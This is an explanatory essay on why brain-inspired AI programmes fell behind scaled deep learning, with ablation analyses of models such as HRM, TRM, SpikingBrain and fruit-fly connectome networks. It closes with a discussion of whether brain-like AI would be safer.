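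The formula also shows how to divide a budget. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the total computation is C ≈ 6ND, and a larger model leaves room for less text. The loss is lowest where one per cent more weights would help exactly as much as one per cent more text. Solving for that point gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are about equal, both exponents are close to a half. With a compute budget ten times larger, the model should then be about three times larger and trained on about three times as much text. Kaplan's group had estimated exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, which for the same increase in budget would mean a model more than five times larger and less than twice as much text.

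To see who was right, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had used about as much computation to train 280 billion weights on only 300 billion tokens. According to the formula, Chinchilla's smaller size raises the size penalty from 0.052 to 0.083, while the extra text cuts the data penalty from 0.251 to 0.163, for a net improvement of 0.057. Chinchilla also did better in practice, scoring 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Competitive forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla beat that more than a year early.

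The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original paper's charts and found that the constants fitted it badly. The fitting software had stopped too soon, and rounding the printed values worsened the fit. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. The original advice still holds, though. The corrected fit agrees with two other methods that Hoffmann's team had used, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the key results hold under three different ways of counting a model's weights.

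I would expect any young field to make mistakes like these, and deep learning made many, but researchers found them with notably little effort. Developers built oversized models for two years before one laboratory discovered by experiment that they were too large. Outsiders then found an error in that laboratory's work using only its charts.

The formula helps explain why companies kept paying once the bills reached millions of dollars, but it came a decade after the ImageNet result, too late to explain how deep learning took the lead.

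### The curve since then

Progress has been less smooth than the formula suggests. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the loss of the company's models after *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki argued that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from this stage.

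Two days later Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures come from OpenAI's tests of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on some of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

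Writers disagree about what caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI was catching up. In gw's view, the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but concedes that the test set is small.

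Mowshowitz also points out that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's products still improved a great deal, mainly because of later training stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gradient descent strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, likewise notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. When one kind of training stalled, developers could turn to another that had its own scores.

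Data mattered as well as size. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's computation, so the ratio may differ at full scale. If it holds, a better, more brain-like architecture is less likely to close the gap with scaled deep learning by itself.

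### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known explanation of deep learning's success is older than most of this evidence. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge "by a large margin."

His evidence is historical. The machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Much the same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to entrants who used statistical methods that did far more computation. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

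Sutton also explained why researchers keep making the mistake of building their own knowledge into AI systems. Doing so helps right away and is satisfying. Computing power grows enormously over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, so a researcher who ignores that growth may seem right until the project ends. By then, the built-in knowledge has often made the system harder to scale.

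Sutton's argument applies only loosely to the brain programmes. He objected to "building in how we think we think", meaning people's ideas about objects, space or chess strategy. He wanted researchers to build in only the "meta-methods" by which a system discovers such things for itself. If the cortex has a general learning procedure, it would be such a method, and MICrONS and Numenta were both looking for one.

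The brain programmes also relied on computation. Blue Brain used a supercomputer from the start, but more computing power only made its simulation bigger or more detailed, because there was no loss function for the extra computation to minimise. Search and learning, by contrast, use computation to improve a score.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in a blog post, *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work rather than disappeared. People designed the convolutional network to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and people labelled the photographs it learned from. Sutton concedes some of this in his essay, where he says that modern vision systems keep "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution was also partly inspired by experiments on cats. Patel and Han's result further supports Brooks, because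 collecting and filtering text takes a lot of human judgement about what is worth learning from.

I find Sutton's lesson more convincing as history than as advice. Evolutionary algorithms, which develop programs by mutation and selection, are also general and benefit from more computation, but they did not come to dominate AI. Sutton's lesson would not have helped someone in 1995 choose between two general methods.

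### Two growth rates

Language models could learn from the internet, which already existed. Neuroscientists have to produce their data one animal at a time.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) estimated in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* how fast it is getting easier to record many neurons at once. They want neuroscience to contribute to safer AI, and one of them, Andreas Tolias, led Baylor's part of MICrONS, so they had no reason to make the field look slow. They used a language model to search 44,000 neuroscience abstracts for large recordings, added the results to older databases, and dropped any study if ten earlier ones had recorded more neurons, which left 151 papers. For each of the two main recording methods, they then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded at once, by year.

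The number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, in which neurons glow as they fire. The computing power that goes into AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At these rates, the number of neurons recorded grows about 4-fold in a decade with electrodes and 76-fold with imaging, while AI computing power grows between 4,000-fold and 1 million-fold.

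| What grows | Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per electrode recording | 5.2 years | 1.9 | about 4-fold |
| Neurons per imaging session | 1.6 years | 6.3 | about 76-fold |
| AI computing power, slower estimate | 10 months | 12 | about 4,000-fold |
| AI computing power, faster estimate | 6 months | 20 | about a million-fold |

The imaging figure makes neuroscience look a little better than it should. Urai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* that imaging more neurons involves trade-offs in timing, signal quality or depth. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) accounts for timing by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of useful readings per second, capped at 200. On that measure, imaging 10,000 neurons five times a second scores the same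 as recording 250 neurons 200 times a second.

The last column makes the gap look larger than it is, because both fields get diminishing returns. Mineault and colleagues found that models of the visual cortex need exponentially more data for steady improvements in predicting how neurons respond, and language models also need their inputs multiplied to keep improving steadily. Comparing doublings is therefore fairer. Neuroscientists got about two or six in a decade, depending on the method, while AI developers got between 12 and 20. That difference is big, but much smaller than the difference between fourfold and millionfold growth suggests.

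A deeper problem with using these rates as an explanation is that AI computing power grew so fast partly as a result of deep learning's success. Chips improved, but companies also bought far more of them because earlier networks had been useful. Money would speed up neuroscience too. Mineault and colleagues think a concerted, well-funded effort could make electrode recordings double every two years, which would mean 32-fold growth in a decade.

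The comparison is more useful for showing what the brain programmes lacked. In 2006, Markram's estimate of what he would need to simulate a human brain was mostly about computing power. Researchers have since simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, though the neurons were highly simplified, and Mineault and colleagues now regard data as the main bottleneck. Imaging one human brain within a decade would take about 50,000 of the fastest electron microscopes they found, working in parallel. Tracing the cells and correcting errors has usually cost more than the imaging.

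### Brain programmes under other management

The revolt of 2014 suggests that bad management may explain why the Human Brain Project fell behind. Other brain programmes had very different management, so their results offer a rough test of this explanation.

The American BRAIN Initiative spent a year letting scientists define its goals, then paid competing teams to build tools. The National Institutes of Health alone put more than $3 billion into it over its first ten years, several times what the Human Brain Project received. The initiative paid for new recording methods and catalogues of cell types, and helped to fund a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. These are excellent results for neuroscience. But sound planning and better tools did not also produce better AI, and none of the standard techniques behind today's language models came out of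 the initiative. That isn't a failure, since it never promised any.

The state sets the direction of the China Brain Project, and brain-inspired computing is one of its stated goals, unlike in the American programme. Chinese researchers have built the Darwin Monkey computer, but the country's leading language models, such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, come from companies outside the project and are transformers trained by gradient descent. The project only began in 2021, so it is too early to judge it, but so far state support for brain-inspired computing has not drawn China's AI companies away from the mainstream approach.

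Numenta had no consortium to manage and could draw on Jeff Hawkins's own money, and it worked on one theory of the neocortex for well over a decade. Its first systems learned sequences by strengthening and weakening individual connections, without gradient descent, and could flag items in a data stream that differed from their predictions. This suited jobs such as monitoring computer servers for faults, but it never rivalled deep learning on images or language. Around 2020, Numenta turned to *sparsity*, the fact that only a small share of the brain's neurons are active at any moment, and used it to make the standard neural networks its rivals built run faster and more cheaply. This was its most marketable idea after fifteen years. The original research moved to a non-profit, the Thousand Brains Project, in 2025.

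Vicarious raised over $100 million from investors including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. In 2017 its researchers published a vision model with brain-like feedback connections that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated visitors. The model needed far fewer training examples than deep networks. This was real progress on one of the weaknesses IARPA had also identified, but the model did not grow into a general vision system. The company moved into industrial robots, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022. Dileep George went to DeepMind and now leads another brain-inspired programme.

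### The awkward case of DeepMind

DeepMind's history counts against the conclusion that neuroscience was a distraction. Demis Hassabis completed a neuroscience doctorate on memory and imagination shortly before he co-founded the company in 2010. Its first famous system learned to play 49 Atari games using only the screen's pixels and the score.

The system was a network that estimated Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each move, gradient descent pushed that estimate towards

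r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new situation, and the last part is the value of the best action available there. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

Training on the frames in the order they appear works badly. Successive frames are almost identical, so the network keeps adjusting to whatever is on the screen and loses what it learned earlier. DeepMind's researchers stored the most recent million frames and trained on random samples from them, a technique called *experience replay*. Neuroscientists had observed something similar in rats. Cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fire in a certain order as a rat runs through a maze, and often fire in that order again while it rests. When DeepMind's researchers switched experience replay off, their system's score in the game Breakout fell from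 about 317 to 10.

Neuroscience deserves only part of the credit. Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, described experience replay in 1992 as a way to learn from fewer trials, two years before the best-known rat recordings. The learning rule belongs to a family of methods that Sutton developed in the 1980s, drawing on psychologists' work on animal conditioning. In the 1990s these methods helped to explain the brain, when Peter Dayan, later a critic of the Human Brain Project, and his colleagues showed that certain dopamine neurons behave much as the methods predict.

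DeepMind differed in how it treated such ideas. Its researchers could test one against a game score in days, keep it if it helped, and then give it more computing power. They didn't need to know whether the hippocampus works that way. They also felt free to move on to other approaches, and DeepMind's current Gemini models are transformers.

DeepMind, which was led by a neuroscientist, has been very successful, but it is hard to know how much the neuroscience contributed. It also had outstanding engineers and, after Google bought it in 2014, more computing power than almost anyone. OpenAI reached the front of the field without a comparable interest in the brain.

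### Weighing the causes

*Bad governance* probably affected how much good neuroscience the money bought much more than whether AI followed from it. It delayed the Human Brain Project by years, but other projects were run differently and also failed to find a learning algorithm that could compete with gradient descent. MICrONS had outside testers, the BRAIN Initiative had careful planning, and Numenta had one determined founder. If management were the main cause, at least one of these should have done conspicuously better.

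A lack of tools convincingly explains why the mapping effort fell behind, since it needed nine years for a cubic millimetre and still left most of the axons unchecked. It explains less about Numenta and Vicarious, which worked from neuroscience that others had already published and could start writing software immediately.

Three people with two graphics cards made the breakthrough in 2012 ahead of far richer programmes, so a lack of money does not explain why the brain programmes fell behind at first. Money became a better explanation with every year after that, and it explains much of the gap now. By 2024 Microsoft, Google and Meta were each spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other equipment, several times what all the brain programmes had received since 2005.

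*Unsuitable hardware* held back spiking networks, which had to train on chips designed for other work. It can't explain why Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project's simulations fell behind, because their sponsors supplied the supercomputers the projects asked for.

That leaves the *premature premise*, which I think explains the most. The neuroscience-first programmes assumed that a sufficiently detailed description of the brain would reveal which of its features make it intelligent. Nobody had a way to identify those features, and more detail only gave researchers more to choose from. Gradient descent avoids this problem because its users don't have to know in advance which features matter. They only need a loss, and training finds weights that lower it.

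Calling brain-inspired megaprojects premature is more than hindsight for two reasons, even though the word could describe any programme that failed. First, Frégnac and Laurent complained in 2014, long before the outcome was known, that the Human Brain Project's simulations had no precise hypothesis to test. Second, where brain research did help AI, as with convolution and perhaps replay, researchers took one idea and tried it on a task where they could measure performance.

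This evidence comes from a handful of famous programmes that aren't independent of each other. The BRAIN Initiative helped to pay for MICrONS, and George worked at Numenta, Vicarious and DeepMind in turn. The programmes also had different goals, and nobody gave two equally good teams the same budget and had only one start from the brain. The years before 2012 allow the fairest comparison of spending, but the decisive result from that period is a single contest in image recognition. Since then, spending has been so unequal that we can learn little from the results about what brain-inspired research could have done with the same resources.

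The history of neural networks is a reason not to read too much into a record of poor results. In 2005, this brain-inspired idea was more than sixty years old and still performed worse than other methods, so a sensible funder could have stopped supporting it. Neural networks mostly lacked data and computing power, but hardly anyone could have proved that at the time.

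## When a brain-inspired model does well, is the brain-like part the reason?

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, published a brain-inspired model that beat some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on a well-known reasoning test. The model had 27 million weights, very few by current standards, and the company credited its brain-like structure for the result. Two months later the foundation behind the test analyzed the model and found that this structure contributed very little.

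A good score reflects the whole system, and a new system usually differs from its rivals in many ways. Better training examples, more computation or longer tuning could each explain the result. The same problem applies to the networks trained on mouse recordings, because blurring the pictures also made an ordinary network more robust.

Researchers separate the causes in two main ways. In an *ablation*, they remove or replace one part of the system, then retrain and retest it. If the score hardly changes, that part contributed little to it. They can also compare the new design with a *matched baseline*, which is an ordinary model of the same size, given the same data, computing power and tuning.

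Matching a brain-inspired model with a conventional one for a fair comparison is hard because a model can use the same weights many times, so one with fewer weights may still do more computation. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network based on the fruit fly's visual system that recognises handwritten digits with 99.34% accuracy. It has roughly a hundredth as many weights as ResNet18, a standard image network, but performs more operations, so whether it counts as efficient depends on whether the goal is to save memory or computation.

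### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from three observations about the brain. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas do. Different levels work at different speeds, which neuroscientists can see as slow and fast brain waves. Many connections also form loops, so the brain can repeatedly refine its answer to a problem.

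Their model, HRM for short, has a fast module and a slow module. Each keeps a *state*, a list of numbers that serves as its working memory. At every step the fast module updates its state z_L, using the slow module's state z_H and the puzzle x:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

After every few fast steps, the slow module updates once:

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

HRM's slow module is supposed to plan while the fast one works out the details. In the published experiments, each pass runs two fast updates and then a slow one, and repeats that sequence once. Both modules are small transformers, so HRM takes its timing from the brain but not its components.

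Each pass produces an answer. The model can then start another pass from the states it has reached, for up to 16 passes in all, and a learned signal can stop it early. During training, gradient descent adjusts the weights after every pass, so the model practices improving unfinished answers.

The test was ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles with small coloured grids. Each puzzle gives two or three pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. HRM solved 40.3% of the puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

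Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with a mouse. They measured how many independent directions each module's activity varied in, using the participation ratio

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the amount of variation in direction i. Four equally active directions give a PR of 4, while activity almost entirely in one direction gives a PR close to 1. After training, the slow module had a PR of about 90 and the fast one about 30, a ratio of 3. In the mouse cortex, the ratio between high and low areas is about 2.25. An untrained HRM showed no such difference, so training produced it. But nobody tested whether it helped to solve puzzles, and Wang and colleagues themselves call this evidence correlational.

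### What happened when ARC Prize replaced the hierarchy

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, in August 2025. It first ran HRM on puzzles it keeps off the internet, and HRM solved 32% of them. The drop from HRM's score on the public puzzles was on the high side of normal, but ARC Prize still thought the score impressive for such a small model. The result was real, but its cause was still unknown.

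The analysts then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. Nobody had tuned the transformer, and HRM used more computation. Both differences favoured HRM, so the hierarchy's contribution may be even smaller.

The repeated passes mattered far more. Allowing a second pass during training raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled the score. The benefit came mainly from training with repeated passes, because a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher even when it had only one pass at test time.

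Wang and colleagues had also compared HRM with a transformer, which scored 21.0%. But their transformer lacked both the hierarchy and the repeated passes, so the comparison could not separate their effects. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) lists results from both groups' experiments for the combinations this comparison left out.

| Model | One pass | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 21.0% | 35.7% |
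| HRM's fast and slow modules | 19% | 39.0% |

Repeated passes added about 15 points to the transformer's score and 20 to HRM's. The hierarchy added about 3 points with repeated passes and nothing without them.

HRM's training was also unusual because it included the example grids from the puzzles it would be tested on, in up to a thousand versions with different colours and orientations. When ARC Prize removed the 560 other puzzles from the training set, HRM still scored 31%. At test time, the model receives only a grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, without the puzzle's examples, so it can't attempt a puzzle that it hasn't trained on. This method is legitimate because the answers stay hidden. But o3-mini and Claude 3.7 had to work from the examples alone, so comparing HRM with them reveals little about the value of a brain-like structure.

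Later studies support this. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) says follow-up work suggests that HRM's gains may come largely from repetition rather than from its explicit hierarchy. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), HRM and transformers that repeat their calculations improved steadily over 16 passes on grid puzzles, while a plain transformer did not improve.

### Less biology, better scores

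Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, complained that HRM's biological arguments made it "incredibly hard" to see why its makers designed it as they did. The HRM paper also had no ablation table. She built a simpler version, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), and justified its design without appealing to biology.

TRM has one two-layer network and two states, the current answer (y) and a scratchpad (z). The network updates the scratchpad six times using the puzzle, the answer and the scratchpad itself, then uses the scratchpad to update the answer. It runs this whole cycle three times per pass, again with up to 16 passes.

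TRM, which has 7 million weights, scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1. It scored 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, compared with 5.0% for HRM. It also solved 85.3% of a set of difficult mazes, compared with 74.5% for HRM. ARC Prize gave the TRM paper first place in its 2025 awards.

Jolicoeur-Martineau then put several of HRM's features back, one at a time, and tested each version on very hard Sudoku puzzles.

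| Version | Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for the two jobs | 82.4% |
| TRM with HRM's shortcut for calculating gradients | 56.5% |
| TRM with one state | 71.9% |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6% |

The shortcut had by far the largest effect. To find out how a weight affects the error in a model that repeats its calculations, a computer normally traces back through the repetitions. Wang and colleagues traced only the last update of each module. This saves memory, and they argued that it is also more realistic, since the brain probably can't replay its whole history to learn. The shortcut is mathematically sound if the states have stopped changing by then, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM's states had not. When she traced back through a whole cycle, accuracy rose by 31 points, so a feature justified on biological grounds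 had been making the model worse.

HRM's two states work well because a solver needs to store both its current answer and its reasoning, which is different from the reason HRM's makers gave. The need for two states may also depend on the rest of the design, since *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites a later version that uses only one.

The version of TRM that did best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes and only 29.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so Jolicoeur-Martineau used a different version for those. Large models were already ahead of TRM. Her results table lists xAI's Grok 4 at 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. TRM is still remarkable for its size, but neither it nor HRM is evidence that large models can't learn this kind of reasoning.

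### Language models with spikes and synapses

Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) built SpikingBrain, a model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer from Alibaba. They changed its architecture and continued its training on about 150 billion tokens, around 2% of what a new model of that kind would need. Most of the knowledge in SpikingBrain therefore comes from an ordinary model. The conversion also lowered the score on the MMLU exam questions, from 74.2% for the original to 65.8% for the smaller version of SpikingBrain.

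The researchers measured these scores with the spikes switched off. When they switched the spikes on and also stored the weights as 8-bit numbers, average accuracy on a set of benchmarks fell slightly, from 70.0% to 68.8%. The spikes, which are meant to save energy, therefore don't explain the model's ability.

SpikingBrain's most impressive result is its speed on long texts. It began answering a million-token prompt 26.5 times as fast as Qwen. The researchers also report a speed-up of more than 100 times at four million tokens, but they extrapolated that figure because they couldn't run Qwen on a text that long. The gain comes mainly from *linear attention*. An ordinary transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles. Linear attention doesn't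 need spikes, and the speed tests ran on ordinary Nvidia chips.

Pan and colleagues calculated the energy saving for idealised hardware. They estimate 0.034 picojoules for each use of a weight, compared with 1.5 for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, a reduction of 97.7%. But 8-bit arithmetic without spikes would use only 0.23 picojoules. So a factor of about 6.5 in the 44-fold saving comes from using 8-bit numbers, which any model can do, and the remaining factor of about 6.8 comes from the spikes. The estimate also leaves out the energy for fetching weights from memory, which is usually more than the arithmetic uses. A chip can skip fetching the weights for inputs that never fire, but only 18.4% of inputs never fired. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), the team's follow-up paper, calls the original saving "theoretical".

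Dragon Hatchling, a model from the company Pathway, was compared with a better baseline. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) reports that it rivals a transformer with GPT-2's architecture when both have the same number of weights, from 10 million to 1 billion, and the same training data. This is good evidence that the design works, but weaker evidence that it is competitive, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and transformers have improved since.

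Matching a transformer's performance also can't show that the brain-like part of a model helps. In Dragon Hatchling, that part is Hebb's learning rule. While the model reads, the connection from neuron i to neuron j grows by Y(i)·X(j), the product of their activities. Linear attention updates its running summary in much the same way, by adding products of two lists of numbers. Pan and colleagues compare this to human memory, Kosowski and colleagues compare it to synapses, and many engineers use it without mentioning the brain. Researchers would need to compare Dragon Hatchling with an ordinary linear-attention model of the same size to learn whether its brain-like part helps.

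### The fruit fly that plays chess

One claim about brain-inspired AI is that a network based on a fruit fly is ten times more efficient than a transformer. It probably comes from *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Joshua Vogelstein, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Jacob Vogelstein, who set up MICrONS.

Yu and colleagues took the connectome of a fruit-fly larva, with about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, and used it as the fixed middle of a network. They trained only the parts that feed information in and read answers out. After learning from 10,000 chess games, the network solved about 60% of a set of puzzles, "nearly 10x better than any size transformer", which puts the transformers at roughly 6%. The factor of ten describes accuracy after a small amount of training, not energy or computing power. With a hundred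 times as many games, the fly network improved only to 63%, and Yu and colleagues then described it as merely competitive with the much larger transformers.

The fly network and the transformers also received different information. The fly network's input stage represents the board as a graph that shows each possible move, whether it is legal and whether it captures a piece. The transformers got the position as a line of text and had to work out the rules from examples. This difference alone might explain a large advantage after only 10,000 games. The researchers didn't test the input stage without the fly's wiring, or with scrambled wiring. In another comparison, a version of the fly network that could look six moves ahead solved 91.7% of the puzzles and beat a larger transformer, but the transformer had no such search.

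The image tests were fairer because the comparison network had a fixed, random middle section and the same number of trainable weights. The fly network scored 98% against 97% on handwritten digits, and 58% against 52% on small colour photographs.

Scrambling is the most direct way to test whether wiring matters. A researcher swaps the endpoints of two connections, so that if neuron a connected to b and c to d, a connects to d and c to b. After many such swaps, every neuron still has as many inputs and outputs as before, but the original pattern of connections is gone. Two studies of adult flies used this method in 2026 and got opposite results.

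In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) began with a fly network that seemed to learn motion detection faster than a random one. But both networks had started from weights trained for the fly's wiring. When they started from equally untrained weights, the fly network was no longer more accurate. Its activity was still slightly lower, but that difference disappeared when Dhiman compared it with a scrambled fly network instead. This last test was not very demanding, because training lasted only 5 or 10 steps and the scrambling made only about one swap for every six connections, which left most of the original wiring in place.

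In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) scrambled the wiring much more thoroughly, leaving less than 1% of the original connections. Their networks learned to add numbers with sums up to 100. They solved 92.8% of new addition problems with the real wiring and 67.9% with scrambled wiring. In a simple language task, the network with the real wiring did better than all 20 scrambled versions.

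This is the best evidence here that biological wiring can help. It doesn't show that the wiring is better than what an engineer would design, since the network used 25 million adjustable weights to do sums that a pocket calculator does perfectly. But it does give researchers a specific difference to investigate. In the real fly network, about 30% of connections are matched by one running in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5% in the scrambled networks. If a random network with as many two-way connections did equally well, engineers could copy that feature without copying the rest of the fly's wiring.

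### In defence of the brain story

A biological idea can be useful even if researchers later discard the biology. Wang and colleagues gave biological reasons for HRM's repeated passes as well as its hierarchy, citing the brain's feedback loops and evidence that brain waves control when learning happens. The hierarchy contributed little, but the repeated passes worked and led to TRM within months. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize described refinement loops as a key part of a promising way to train very small networks.

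That is a good argument for letting researchers look for ideas wherever they like, but a weaker one for funding an idea because it came from the brain. HRM drew attention to a neglected method, but nobody needed to study the cortex to find it. As ARC Prize pointed out, the Universal Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2018, already had repeated passes and a learned stopping signal.

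Supporters can also reply that small teams can't afford thorough comparisons, which is true for large language models but much less convincing for small models. Pan and colleagues trained on hundreds of chips, so a second full training run without the brain-like parts would have been a serious expense. But ARC Prize's complete run of HRM on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles cost $148.50, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's Sudoku experiments each took less than 36 hours on one graphics chip. A team that can't afford a large baseline can still train baselines at several small sizes and report whether its model's advantage grows or shrinks with size.

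### What to ask for

Someone reading about a new brain-inspired model can learn a lot from a few questions:

1. *How well does the model do without the brain-like part?* The researchers should retrain it with an ordinary replacement and change nothing else.
2. *Does a scrambled version do as well?* If random wiring or shuffled brain data gives the same benefit, the biological details aren't responsible.
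3. *Did the ordinary model get the same help?* This includes its input format, practice material, tuning and any search at test time.
4. *What does "efficient" refer to?* It could mean fewer weights, examples, operations or joules. For energy, a measurement on a real chip is worth much more than an estimate.
5. *How much do the results vary between runs?* The real fly wiring averaged 92.8% at addition, but one of its four runs reached only 78.8%.
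6. *Does the advantage last as the models get more data and computing power?* A lead after 10,000 games may be gone after a million.
7. *Has anyone outside the team tested it on hidden problems?* For HRM, this lowered the score by about nine points and led to the experiments that explained it.

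## Would brain-like AI be safer?

Brain-like AI could be worth building even if it never outperformed ordinary models, as long as it was safer. Its supporters expect it to be safer because they think it would cope better with unfamiliar or misleading inputs, have values closer to human ones, be easier to understand, and arrive slowly enough for people to prepare.

A system can have any of these advantages without the others. A robot that sees as reliably as a person could still pursue goals that nobody wants. Safety also depends on what the designers copy. An accurate emulation of a kind person would presumably still be kind, but a machine that used only the brain's learning algorithm would have whatever goals its programmers gave it.

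### Choosing what to copy

People may not be a good model for safe machines, since they wage wars, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation. Mineault and colleagues accept this objection in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, their 2024 roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer. They add that great intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and that copying an unusually good person might not help, since even identical twins can turn out very differently.

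They therefore recommend that researchers copy useful traits, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate, and leave out aggression and the desire for power. This works only if the useful traits can be separated from the harmful ones. Understanding what other people are thinking, for example, helps a person both cooperate and deceive.

The roadmap evaluates eight proposals, though shorter versions leave out the evolutionary curriculum. It covers three kinds of safety work: robustness, *specification* (getting a system to do what people meant rather than what they literally asked for), and *assurance* (checking that it does).

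| Proposal | What researchers would do | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the senses | Train networks to predict how sensory neurons respond, then work out what makes perception reliable | Robustness |
| Virtual animals and people | Model brain activity, behaviour and the body together in a virtual world | Human-like behaviour |
| Detailed brain models | Simulate neurons and their connections from the bottom up | Human-like behaviour |
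| Cognitive architectures | Build separate modules for jobs such as perception and planning, and check each one | Human-like reasoning, assurance |
| Training on brain data | Adjust existing AI models to match recordings from people's brains | Specification, robustness |
| Evolutionary curriculum | Train AI in stages that follow evolution, from movement to abstract thought | Specification |
| The brain's goals | Infer what the brain rewards, and give AI the desirable parts | Specification |
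| Neuroscience methods | Study artificial networks with tools that scientists developed for brains | Assurance |

Robustness has the most evidence behind it, because networks trained on brain data have often coped better with noise and attacks than ordinary ones. Mineault and colleagues simulated how far this could go. They used an artificial network that already resisted attacks as a stand-in for the brain, and trained other networks to imitate its internal activity. With the smallest data set, the imitators classified 62% of the attacked examples correctly, compared with 45% for networks that had learned only from labels. Adversarial training alone reached 68%, and adding imitation raised that by at most one percentage point. In a further test on pictures, the benefit of imitation shrank and then disappeared as the researchers added noise to the activity the networks copied, and recordings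 from real brains are very noisy.

The roadmap concludes that the direct path from brain data to robust AI is "rather narrow". In 2024 it offered no theory of why brain data helps at all. The 2026 study of networks matched to human brain scans has since found that one simple explanation, a preference for coarse structure, could not account for most of the benefit.

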